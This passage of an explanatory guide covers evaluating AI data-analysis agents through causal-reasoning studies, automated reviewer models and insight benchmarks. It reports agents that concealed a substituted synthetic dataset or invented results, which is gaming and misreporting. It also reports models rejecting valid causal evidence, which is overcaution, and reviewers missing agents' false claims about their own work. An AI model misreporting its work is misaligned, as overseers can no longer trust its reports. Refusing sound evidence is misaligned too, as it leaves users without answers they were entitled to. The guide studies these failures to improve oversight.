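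Mathematica, a policy research company, got much better results on easier tasks. Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, describe 35 tasks using US census survey data, some on population figures and others on causal estimates. With code, ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 92% across models on the population figures, and varied more on the causal tasks. Without data or code, the errors were often large enough to change a decision. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, the longer paper on the same tests, add that clear documentation and structured prompts were critical.

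These results are compatible with CausalVerify's, because each of Mathematica's tasks had a validated answer to match. A perfect score shows that a model can carry out a causal method on data that suit the method. The same model could still apply the method to sentence 4 and report a precise estimate of an effect that doesn't exist.

### Whether agents hold back when the evidence is missing

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested both abilities on newer models. Each task comes with a story that describes what causes what. Some tasks ask for effects that nobody could work out from the data provided, and the correct response is to decline. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 96.1% of its yes-or-no decisions (including whether to answer at all) correct on an exam modeled on real datasets and 90.4% on a harder one. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined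 only about half of the unanswerable ones. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be estimated when it couldn't.

Every model's 95% intervals missed the true value too often, even when the effect could be estimated. About three-quarters of the misses happened because the intervals were too narrow, not because the estimates were badly wrong. The test is easier than a business analysis in one respect, because it provides a reliable account of the causes behind the data, which no customer table includes.

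Okumura's June 2026 study shows how much a model's caution about causal claims depends on the request. It used six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that couldn't establish a cause. In one, report-writing time fell 40% at a firm that had also improved its workflow. Four models answered two versions of each scenario ten times, giving 480 answers. One version asked them to examine the data from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice to present at a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation, but not if it only used a general phrase such as "please consider carefully".

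Okumura then collected a new batch of advice and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Cautious when asked to examine causes | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after being asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
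| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Of the 35 cautious answers to requests for advice, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, the user assumed that the company would act and asked, for example, how to present the case. Only one of the 200 answers in those scenarios was cautious.

Okumura concludes that the models can recognize the problems but that the pressure to be helpful suppresses their caution. The design doesn't fully support that explanation, because the request that produced caution had asked about causal relationships. The results do show that the models raised the issue when asked about it and seldom did otherwise. All the prompts were in Japanese and about one subject. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of them and agreed with 90%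 of the scores.

This failure is separate from failing to estimate. A model can know the reasons why a correlation may not be causal and still leave them out of a memo. Asking it one more question may fix that, though better statistical code won't. For sentence 4, the manager can ask, "What else could explain the difference in churn, and which columns would show it?"

The manager then has to check whether the answer changed the recommendation. Okumura's score counts the caveats but doesn't measure whether the model withdrew its advice. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether models identified the flaw in a causal claim and whether they still endorsed the claim. It tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 cases. The models identified the flaw in 77–91% of the cases, but in about half of all cases they identified it and endorsed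 the claim anyway. A report has the same fault if it warns of confounding in one paragraph and recommends expanding the program in the next.

### Rejecting sound evidence

An agent that flags every causal claim as doubtful would do perfectly in Okumura's study, because none of the six scenarios justified one. But it would be useless to a company that runs experiments, because it would also flag the causal claims that those experiments justify.

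Geng and colleagues tested for this by mixing 50 valid causal claims with 50 invalid ones. The valid ones came from designs such as randomized trials, lotteries and natural experiments.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every bad claim, but it also rejected 20 of the 50 good ones. Testing it only on bad claims would not have revealed those mistakes. These models are old and the sample is small, so current agents may have different error rates.

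Asking a model to think again can make this worse. In another of the researchers' tests, a user challenged each model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. Okumura's follow-up sentence is gentler, but that study doesn't show whether it would also lead a model to abandon a sound conclusion.

A useful refusal is specific. Geng and colleagues give credit only if the model names the problem, states what information would settle it, and declines to endorse the claim until that information is available, so a model gets no credit for saying only that "more research is needed." For sentence 4, a model could say that large accounts may be more likely both to train and to stay, and that breaking down churn by account size would show whether this explains the gap.

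If the manager still hopes that training works, the company can test it by randomly assigning new customers to receive training or not. Detecting a fall in churn from 20% to 14% with 80% power takes about 610 customers in each group. Suppose the company runs this trial, counts every customer in the group they were assigned to, and finds churn of 20% without training and 14% with it. The 95% interval for the reduction is about 2 to 10 points, and the company can now say that "training cuts churn". An agent that replies that correlation isn't causation is dismissing the best evidence the company has. If the company followed that agent's advice and went without training, it would lose about 600 more customers out of every 10,000 who join in a year.

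A company can test its agent for both errors by making the same request twice, once with the results of this trial and once with the original table. The agent should accept the causal claim from the trial, but for the original table it should ask how the customers came to be trained.

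## Using a second model to review findings

The checks so far take a person's time, and a manager who receives dozens of agent reports a week will want to automate them. One option is a fixed check, a short program that applies one rule, such as counting duplicate customers. Another is a text-only reviewer, a language model that reads the finished report. A third is a full-access reviewer, a language model that also has the data, the code and the execution log, and ideally can run its own code.

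### What each kind of review can catch

| Error | Fixed check | Text-only reviewer | Full-access reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number with no source in the log | Yes | Only if the report contradicts itself | Yes |
| Customers counted twice | Yes | No | Yes, if it counts them |
| A p-value that doesn't match its test statistic | Yes | Only if the report gives both | Yes |
| Tests missing from the report | Yes, if they left p-values in the log | No | Yes, including charts used as tests |
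| A causal verb without an experiment | Only by searching for listed words | Yes | Yes, and it can look for confounders |
| A valid number that answers the wrong question | No | Only if the report defines the number | Yes, if it knows the purpose |

Sentence 2 of the made-up report ("Annual-plan customers spend significantly more") rests on a table that lists each of 100 customers twice. `df["customer_id"].duplicated().sum()` returns 100 when it should return 0. Recomputing the p-value doesn't reveal the error, because t = 2.13 with 198 degrees of freedom does give 0.034. A reviewer model that sees only the text might ask for the sample size, but it could ask the same about a sound report.

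A second model can find faults that no fixed check was written to find, but unlike a fixed check, it may miss the same fault on the next run.

### A review that made one answer worse

KDnuggets gave each of its agent's answers a full-access review by opening a clean session, pasting in the answer, attaching the same file and asking the model to verify every number for a presentation to executives.

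On the file of 40 orders, the reviewing model ran code and corrected the invented counts of orders and pending deliveries. It then approved the claim that shipping was getting faster, although it had already counted the 18 undelivered orders that could explain the apparent improvement. It also approved 2.6 days as the delivery time, a figure that leaves out the wait before shipping.

The review of the Olympic file fixed one real error, a medal share that counted entries instead of athletes, but it also changed a roughly correct conclusion. The first answer was that height barely matters, based on averages 0.3 cm apart. The review replaced these with 176.4 cm for medalists and 175.5 cm for other athletes, and concluded that taller athletes do seem to win more medals. No consistent grouping of the file gives 175.5 cm, and the usable rows show no evidence of a link (p = 0.87). The review ran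 no code and did not mention the 226 missing heights, which were the real problem.

Two reviews are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a reviewer with access to the data may not use it. The manager should therefore first look for the code that the reviewer ran. The manager can't judge a verdict by its wording, because KDnuggets found that the right and wrong verdicts sounded equally confident.

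### Sensitivity and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a faulty claim or object to a sound one. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty claims it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims it flags.

| Reviewer | Faulty claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Faulty claims among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% | None passed |
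| Selective | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 67% | 4 of 76 (5%) |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | No flags | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The reviewer that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, but the manager would still have to recheck all 100 claims. The one that flags nothing raises no false alarms but is equally useless, because it catches no errors. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity gives 0 for both and 80 − 10 = 70 percentage points for the selective reviewer.

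Flags are less reliable when faulty claims are rare, just as significant results are less reliable when real effects are rare. If only 5 of the 100 claims were faulty, the selective reviewer would flag 4 of them and 9 or 10 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right.

Language models can behave like the reviewer that flags everything. In June, Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six models for a statistical review of single claims, and all six criticized every claim, including the valid ones. Counting criticisms would have given every model a perfect sensitivity, so the researchers counted a detection only when the model named the specific flaw. They planted three kinds of bad statistic:

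- A customer retention rate of 75% with a 95% interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 accounts. An interval that narrow would take about 8 million accounts.
- A p-value of 0.00003 from an advertising experiment in 14 areas. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of the 14, so the p-value can't be below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.
- A correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical cases. Measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75.

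| Model | Named the impossible interval | Named the impossible p-value | Named the implausible correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

A fixed check could have ruled out the p-value with one division, but someone would have had to know to write that check. All six models now have successors, so the percentages may not apply to current models used as reviewers.

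The models did worse when the bad statistic was one of several pieces of evidence. In a simulated workplace chat where four sources disagreed, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Opus 4.5 always caught the impossible interval when it appeared in a single claim, but questioned it in only 15% of its reasoning about the chat.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist naming the exact checks to make. For some models, this lowered reliance on the impossible statistics more than reliance on valid ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring a source and 1 means adopting its estimate, GPT-5.4's reliance fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for the impossible statistics, but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley report that the checklist produced blanket skepticism, because models that came to rely less on the impossible statistics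 also relied less on valid ones, but that description is too harsh for models like GPT-5.4. Haiku, Qwen and OLMo relied on the impossible statistics about as much as before, or more.

These results suggest giving a reviewer one finding at a time and asking it to name the flaw and show the calculation.

### Planted errors in finished manuscripts

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. Each error contradicted something that remained in the manuscript, so a careful reader could find it without the data. One edit added "(p = 0.08)" to a sentence claiming a significant improvement. Another reversed a trend, so that accuracy fell with depth in the text but rose in the tables. Others strengthened a claim, for example from matching earlier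 methods to beating all of them.

The models detected 12.1% of the errors overall. From the text alone, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid p-values and 36% of the numbers that contradicted the results, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%, respectively. Neither model caught any reversed trends. Apart from invalid p-values, Pixtral-Large caught at most 36% of any type of error, including the strengthened claims.

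This pattern makes sense because a reader can spot the word "significantly" beside p = 0.08 in a single sentence, but has to check the text against a table elsewhere to spot a reversed trend. Both models are old, and newer ones probably do better.

Adding an instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised detection to 22.2%. Alharbi tried this instruction only on manuscripts with planted errors, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms it would cause on sound manuscripts. Invented comments are a risk, since half of the text-only reviews described figures the models had not received.

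### Adding the data, the code and the log

Some faults can't be detected from the finished paper alone. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a research agent, Agent Laboratory, that created a synthetic dataset instead of using the one supplied. According to its log, it did this to speed up the work, but the finished paper didn't mention the substitution. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, notes that a model auditor in the 2025 study was far better at finding hidden flaws when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper.

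In November, Dong compared fixed checks with a model auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, on reports of computed results and on small scientific data tables. The auditor read each item four times without running code, and one objection was enough to flag the item.

| Items | Flagged by fixed checks | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that disagree with their results file or log | 49 of 49 | Not measured separately |
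| Reports with the same wrong number in all three places | 0 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Sound reports | 0 of 74 | 12 of 74 |
| Faulty data tables | 92 of 140 | 65 of 140 |
| Sound data tables | 0 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The fixed check on the reports traced each number to its source, so it accepted a wrong number that was the same everywhere it appeared. The model often worked out the answer from the code by hand, which showed, for example, that a result reported as 1,000 should have been 1. It flagged two of the 23 based on wrong calculations. A different fixed check, which reran the program and compared its output with the report, caught 70 of the 74 faulty reports. So a company that reruns every script needs the model less for this kind of error.

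On the data tables, fixed checks and the model found partly different faults, and together they flagged 112 of the 140. The model was better at noticing inconsistent values, such as an average atomic radius far too small for the atoms because it was in the wrong unit. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, the fault behind sentence 2, although each table had only about 120 rows.

Dong also read all 12 objections to the sound reports and found that eight correctly identified defects that Dong hadn't intended. A company that measures its reviewer's false alarms should also read the objections, or it may count correct ones as false alarms.

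The auditor's instructions also affected its results. In a test on scientific programs, the auditor first saw a description of a whole research problem, although each program was supposed to carry out only one step. Over eight readings, it flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When the instructions named the step, these rates fell to 72.8% and 36.0%, which lowered sensitivity but widened the gap between the two rates from 19 to 37 points. On general programming tasks, eight readings raised sensitivity from 10.7% to 30.0%, but by then the auditor had also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

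He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, gave a fixed checker and a language model the same evidence. They expressed research claims as rules, such as "method A beats method B on these four datasets", and altered the tables to make the claims false. The checker caught all 553 alterations and raised no false alarms on 19 sound cases. The language model, GPT-6-Luna, caught 342 alterations without a calculator and 319 with one. The checker's perfect score is unsurprising because the alterations broke the rules it tests.

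The checker also found two unplanted errors in published papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. One paper described a method as 8.4 times faster, but the training times in its own table, 5,128.3 and 592.1, give a ratio of 8.7. The main limitation is coverage, since an agent wrote a faithful rule, with evidence to test it on, for only 54 of 243 published claims.

Causal claims are especially hard to check with fixed rules. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted 11 flaws in short descriptions of causal studies. A keyword search found two, and a language-model system found eight without a false alarm. The descriptions were artificial and their flaws were clear, so real reports are probably harder to check.

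Giving a model the log doesn't guarantee that it will compare the log with the report. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores reviewers by sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. On cases where an agent's claims contradicted the actual state of its work, two reviewers given the full log scored −0.27 and −0.94, so they flagged sound cases more often than faulty ones. A system that searched the log and checked the agent's actions against the final state scored 0.90.

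A reviewer with evidence from the runs can also keep false alarms low. In *ReproBridge* (2026), Codex and Claude reviewed attempts to reproduce machine-learning results, and each wrongly flagged only four of 779 valid outcomes (0.5%). This task differed from reviewing the single claims that all six models criticized, so access to evidence may not fully explain the difference in false alarms.

### What passing an audit meant in the analyst study

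Bertran and colleagues needed an automatic auditor because nobody could read all of their nearly 5,000 analyses. In pilot runs, some agents invented all their results, and others recalled the published answer instead of analyzing the data.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a critical reviewer for a leading journal. For each run, it received the final report and the full transcript, including the code and its output. It scored the analysis from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether the analysis estimated the specified quantity, whether the method suited the study design and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. It then gave an overall verdict. If it couldn't find the results the report claimed, it had to score every criterion 0.

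About two-thirds of the runs passed, but the passing runs still disagreed with one another. The auditor evaluated each run separately, so it could reject an indefensible analysis but could not detect whether someone had run 50 defensible ones and kept the most favorable. A pass therefore meant that the auditor had found no disqualifying fault in that run, which does not establish that the conclusion was right.

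The auditor also didn't consistently catch a simple error. In fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent reported support for a hypothesis when its estimate pointed the other way, or the reverse. The researchers corrected these cases with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the predicted direction.

The auditor, which was also Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of the runs by Sonnet 4.5 and 26–48% of the runs by the other three models. Sonnet may have produced better analyses, but the auditor may also have favored its own model's habits, and these rates aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. Bertran and colleagues say that how to evaluate such auditors is an open question.

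### Checking a statistic against a chart

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, built a review step into a data-analysis agent called EDAgent. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs code and records each statistic.
2. A model names something that could make the statistic misleading, such as an outlier or a very small group, and requests a chart that would show it.
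3. The agent draws the chart.
4. A model compares the chart with the statistic and decides to retain, qualify or reconsider the original interpretation.

In one example, cars with more horsepower sold less (r = −0.34). The chart showed one car, the Dodge Viper, far from the rest, with about 450 horsepower and low sales. EDAgent kept the correlation but warned that it might depend on that car, and suggested recalculating it without the Viper. EDAgent couldn't do this itself, because its charts don't trigger new calculations. The warning is useful, but the chart doesn't show how much the correlation would change.

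Fu and colleagues say their method provides "traceability rather than formal statistical validity". A reader can trace a finding from the computed number through the chart to the final wording, but the false-positive rate of the model's chart reviews is unknown. Some faults don't show up in an ordinary scatter plot. If every customer appears twice in the data, the duplicate points overlap exactly and the chart looks normal. A chart also doesn't show how many other relationships the agent tested.

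GPT-5.1 both helped run EDAgent and graded its 87 reports, so the evaluation provides little evidence that the reports' interpretations were correct. Even so, GPT-5.1 gave only 53% of the reports full marks for pointing out important problems in the data.

### Dividing the work among code, a model and a person

Fixed code should handle any check that a rule can settle. It can rerun the script, match reported numbers to the output, count rows and duplicate customers, recompute p-values and count the tests in the log. The results from Dong and the claim checker directly support using code to trace, rerun and compare numbers. None of these experiments evaluated automatic counting of tests, but counting logged p-values is mechanical. Somebody also needs to look for tests whose p-values weren't logged.

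A model with full access should then look for problems the rules don't cover, such as impossible combinations of values, unjustified exclusions and causal wording. For sentence 4, it could consider whether large accounts were more likely to take the training, then run the comparison. Code and a model together found 112 faulty tables, compared with 92 for code alone, which supports using both. Choosing a model from a different company than the agent's is a reasonable precaution, but the models in Dong's comparisons between companies also differed in ability and settings, so the results don't show that changing the company itself helps.

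A person should decide whether the number answers the question, whether the right customers are in the table and whether the evidence is strong enough for the decision. The support for this recommendation is weaker and comes mainly from KDnuggets' examples, where the right answer depended on what delivery time meant to customers and why values were missing. None of these studies tested whether a person working with both kinds of automatic review makes better decisions about business reports.

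The person should also recheck a random sample of the findings that passed, because any faulty findings the automatic review missed will be among them. If a sample of 60 contains no faulty findings, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the findings that passed are faulty.

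## What insight benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Testing an agent on shuffled tables and repeated runs takes work, so a manager may prefer to rely on a published score. Several benchmarks resemble the manager's request for anything worth knowing, because they give an agent a table and a broad goal. But they mostly measure how many of the expected findings the agent reports, not how many of its other findings are false.

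### How InsightBench scores an agent

Sahu, Puri and colleagues (2024), in *InsightBench*, built 100 synthetic tables of 500 rows each, modeled on a large company's records of IT incidents, expenses, equipment and staff. They planted patterns in the tables by formula. For example, this formula makes an IT department take longer and longer to resolve incidents:

resolution time = 1 + slope × (date opened − first date in the data)

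Annotators then wrote an answer key for each table, with a goal, a series of questions and the insights that answer them. The 100 keys contain 475 insights. The agent sees the goal and the table's structure, chooses its own questions, runs code, and returns a list of insights and a summary.

The insight-level score comes from a language model, Llama 3 70B, which compares the agent's sentences with the key:

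1. Take one planted insight, and rate how close each of the agent's sentences is to it.
2. Keep the highest rating.
3. Repeat for every planted insight, and average the ratings that were kept.

Suppose a table has four planted insights. Agent A reports four sentences rated 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its score is the average, 0.8. Agent B reports the same four sentences and ten false ones, each rated about 0.1. B also scores 0.8, because only the highest rating for each planted insight counts. An extra sentence can therefore raise the score but never lower it. For example, an agent that isn't sure whether resolution times rose or fell can report both and get credit for the right one.

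Real agents behave much like Agent B on this benchmark. AgentPoirot, which Sahu and colleagues built as a baseline, asks three main questions and four follow-ups to each, so it reports 15 insights per table. The average answer key has 4.75, so about ten of the 15 have no effect on the score, whether they are true or false.

The summary-level score is a single rating of how close the agent's summary is to the reference summary. Ten true claims that aren't in the reference might lower it as much as ten false ones, because either could make the two summaries less alike. The rating model isn't given the table or the code, and its instructions don't mention false claims. AgentPoirot's summary includes only its top three insights, so this score wouldn't cover most of its false claims.

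A high rating also doesn't require a statistical test. One planted insight was that asset costs were "significantly higher" in the HR department. The agent said HR's average of $4,874 was significantly higher than the $1,967 average for other departments. Its answer received 0.81, with a small deduction for using "significantly" in a general sense. Sentence 2 of the made-up report could do well on this measure even though its table lists every customer twice.

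The benchmark treats causal claims similarly. Its "diagnostic" insights explain why something happened, and its example is a word cloud of the most common words in incident descriptions. A word cloud could suggest a cause to investigate, but it is no evidence that the cause is real.

Sahu and colleagues ran one test for false positives. They varied the slope in one table from −0.1 to 0.9 and checked whether AgentPoirot still reported that resolution times were increasing. It never did when the slope was below 0.1, and the researchers took this to mean that it had produced no false positives. But they looked for only one claim, in versions of one table, so the agent may have made other false claims that nobody counted. The published formula also contains no random noise, so the test doesn't cover what makes sentence 1 hard to judge, which is that six noisy months can look like a trend. If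 the researchers applied the formula literally, a slope of −0.1 would also have made resolution times negative after ten days.

With GPT-4o and specific goals, AgentPoirot scored 0.60 at the insight level and 0.44 at the summary level. When given a general request for interesting findings instead, it scored 0.40 and 0.33. GPT-4o is old now, but the comparison still matters to managers because their requests are often that general.

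### InsightEval and the cost of extra claims

Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, examined a random sample of 50 InsightBench items and described five kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague goal | Find an imbalance in how incidents are distributed, with no measure or period given |
| Undefined type | A question has the type "time series", which is not one of the benchmark's four types |
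| Question that doesn't fit the table | Compare departments, in a table with no department column |
| Unreasonable insight | The data are insufficient to identify trends for cost-reduction goals, although the table has that category |
| Repeated insight | Two entries in one key both say that hardware incidents are mostly about printers |

Repetition distorts the score because an agent that notices the printers gets credit twice. The "unreasonable" example is less convincing, because a category can appear in a table and still have too few rows to show a trend. "Insufficient data" is then sometimes the only valid finding, and a benchmark that removes such answers rewards agents for always finding something.

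The researchers also objected that InsightBench ignores an agent's wrong insights. In November 2025 they released InsightEval, a revised benchmark with 100 tables and ten insights for each. It keeps the InsightBench calculation under the name recall and adds precision, which works in the opposite direction. For each of the agent's sentences, precision takes the highest rating against any insight in the key, then averages these over all the sentences. The two combine into an F1 score:

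F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Agent B's precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 10 × 0.1) / 14 = 0.30. The table shows the effect of other kinds of extra sentence.

| What the agent reports | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four planted insights | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| The four, plus ten false claims | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| The four, plus ten true claims that aren't in the key | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
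| The four, plus ten rewordings of them (each rated 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The new measure penalizes any claim that is missing from the answer key, so it penalizes true discoveries outside the key as much as unsupported claims. It does not penalize repetition.

One of the published examples shows both problems. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet analyzed a table of employees and reported that 1.94% of the IT department had no manager. This agrees with its other figures, in which 76 of the department's 103 people report to one manager and 25 to another, leaving two. The answer key doesn't mention these two people, so the finding lowers the agent's precision score. Seven of the agent's 12 findings restate the imbalance between the two managers, and all seven count in its favor.

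Zhu and colleagues use a novelty score to try to credit true discoveries that are missing from the answer key. Three language models review each insight that matched nothing in the key, and it counts as correct if at least two accept it. The models receive the goal, the table's structure and earlier insights, but not the table's rows. They can therefore judge whether a claim is plausible but can't check it against the data. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.2% of AgentPoirot's insights either matched the key or passed this review. The other 23.8% can't be treated as the rate of false claims, because the review can accept false claims that sound plausible and reject true ones that are surprising.

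The same agent had the best F1, at 0.59. The researchers prefer F1 to recall partly because it was closer to the scores of ten human experts. But F1 was higher than recall for every agent, so this shows only that the experts' scores were higher than the recall scores.

### Errors in the answer keys

InsightEval's answer key contains errors, which make its scores less reliable. For one table of 500 incidents, the first insight in the key is that a caller named David Loo reported significantly more incidents than anyone else. The ninth is that every caller reported exactly 125, and the tenth describes this uniformity as interesting. These can't all be true, so an agent would have to contradict itself to get full marks. An agent that counted the incidents per caller correctly would disagree with part of the key.

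The answer key for the employee table lists a manager with 76 staff as having "304% more" than a manager with 25. The correct figure is 204% more, because 76 is 3.04 times 25. At least five of the key's ten insights describe this imbalance, so an agent can earn about half the available credit by noticing it.

A language model, o3-mini, helped write the new questions and insights, and people then checked them. Human reviewers rated the finished benchmark 93.5% correct and 95% coherent. Contradictions and arithmetic mistakes still got through in two published examples, though two examples are too few to show that those figures are wrong. The many errors in text-to-SQL benchmarks suggest that answer keys can be unreliable even when the questions are much narrower. A reader should look at some of the answers that the benchmark marked wrong before treating a low score as a failure of the agent.

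### Counting the findings instead of rating them

An average similarity of 0.6 could mean that the agent roughly matched every planted insight, scoring 0.6 on each, or that it matched two closely and missed the others.

*CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) therefore replaced the ratings with a yes-or-no verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether the agent had found each of 428 InsightBench insights, and the score is the share found. In July, Heuillet and Peddiraju used this score to compare AgentPoirot with their own agent, also called CIPHER, which drafts ten plans, carries out five in parallel and merges the results.

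| Model | AgentPoirot | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.8% | 48.6% |

The differences between the agents were small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Both agents found only about half of the insights, even though the researchers gave them the questions the annotators had used to find those insights. CIPHER did much better on questions with a single checkable answer, getting 83.4% right with Haiku and 81.6% with DeepSeek. So an agent's score on such questions is a poor guide to how it handles open ones.

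The percentage of insights found is easier to understand than a similarity score, but false claims still don't lower it. Some tasks discourage padding by asking for a fixed number of insights, such as five, but an agent that finds fewer could still fill the remaining places with false claims.

### Checklists from real records

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that planting patterns makes a task more like information retrieval than open-ended analysis. In February they published DDR-Bench, which uses real records on hospital patients, people who wore activity sensors, and companies that file annual reports in the United States.

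The answer key comes from material that the agent never sees. For the hospital patients, the agent gets the structured tables, and the researchers withhold the clinicians' notes. GPT-5 mini turned the notes into a checklist of facts, and more than 50 experts screened the facts to confirm that an analyst could infer them from the tables. The company checklists come from the text of the annual reports, and the sensor checklists come from surveys of the participants. The checklists contain 2,058 facts about 291 patients, participants and companies. The agent is told to analyze one of them, without a specific question, and decides when to stop.

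GPT-5 mini then checks the agent's insights against each fact. The table gives the share of facts that the final reports supported.

| Model | Hospital | Sensors | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.0% | 38.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.5% | 38.4% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28.3% | 38.6% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.5% | 36.8% | 21.1% |

Newer models have since replaced these and probably find more. The checker's decisions scored around 90% against human annotations, on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. It was sometimes too strict with insights that described a pattern without giving the numbers.

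Agents often failed because they didn't know what to look for. The open model Qwen3-Next-80B scored an average of 28% on its final reports, but 43% when the researchers turned each checklist fact into a direct question. For the companies, its score rose from 31% to 71%. Managers should therefore name the attribute or period of interest when they can.

The checklists are a better answer key than planted formulas because the data are real and noisy and the facts come from a separate source. But the score is still a form of recall, measuring how much of the checklist a model's insights support. For insights that support nothing on the checklist, GPT-5 mini compared pairs of models and chose the one whose insights it judged more useful. The models with the highest scores also tended to win these comparisons. This doesn't show that the unlisted insights were true, because a false insight can look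 useful.

Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring validity in two smaller checks. In one, they read 206 cases in which a model had missed a fact. In 58% of them, the model hadn't explored the data enough. In others, it misread the data, such as by taking a downward trend for an upward one, or made causal claims that the data didn't support. The researchers say such overreaching was common in the more powerful models. But they sampled missed facts rather than reported findings, so the check can't show what share of an agent's findings are false.

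The other check covered a sample of 1,850 insights and counted statements that were correct but that the model couldn't have inferred from the data it was given. The rates were low, at 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0% for GPT-5.2. In some cases, a model attributed a change in a company's finances to a real acquisition that wasn't in the data. In others, it was given only part of a patient's medication list and added drugs usually prescribed for the diagnosis. By design, the count excludes unsupported statements that were also wrong, which would do a manager the most harm.

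### Grading the analysis as well as the answer

Some evaluations grade how the agent worked instead of checking its findings against an answer key. The BLADE benchmark, which supplied the datasets for the shuffling test of GPT-5.2-Codex, grades analytical decisions such as which variables represent the question, how to transform the data and which statistical model to fit. It compares these decisions with those of expert analysts. This can expose an agent that reaches the expected conclusion by an unsuitable method, which comparing findings alone can't do, but it doesn't rule out selective reporting.

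*InsightChain* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) provides a rubric for agents that explore a table and present one finding as a chart. A language model gives up to ten points each for how broadly the agent explored, how well it focused, how rigorously it tested its hypothesis, how clearly it communicated the result and how good the chart was.

The researchers also had a data-analysis expert audit three yes-or-no judgments about the reports, which a separate AI system had made first:

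- **Factual correctness.** Every reported number and direction has to agree with the output of the code and, where relevant, with the chart.
- **Effect size.** The report has to state a magnitude, such as a difference, percentage, ratio or correlation. A p-value alone isn't enough.
- **Practical meaning.** The finding has to matter to someone in the field, which the expert judged separately from whether it was correct.

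The first two would catch real faults in the made-up report. Sentence 2 fails on effect size because it gives a p-value but no difference in dollars. It could still pass on factual correctness, because the code did return p = 0.034. The audit compares the report with the output but doesn't check whether the rows behind the output were right. It also provides little evidence of how often agents fail, since it relied on one expert and its records cover 37 cases chosen because they were disputed. The three judgments aren't part of the rubric score.

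The rubric can reward a negative result. In one example, the agent hypothesized that hybrid work weakens the link between stress and productivity, found and reported no significant difference (p = 0.26), and scored 8.9 out of 10. This is useful because InsightBench has no comparable way to reward an agent for rejecting its own hypothesis.

The workflow that Sun and colleagues recommend is statistically flawed because the agent picks the most promising pattern in a table and then tests it on the same rows. A chance pattern can therefore pass the test, as the renewal index did. The researchers also treat the number of reported p-values as a sign of deeper analysis. Their agent averaged 1.13 per analysis, compared with 0.26 for a simpler one. But an extra p-value may come from a careful test or just another comparison, and readers can't tell which from the count.

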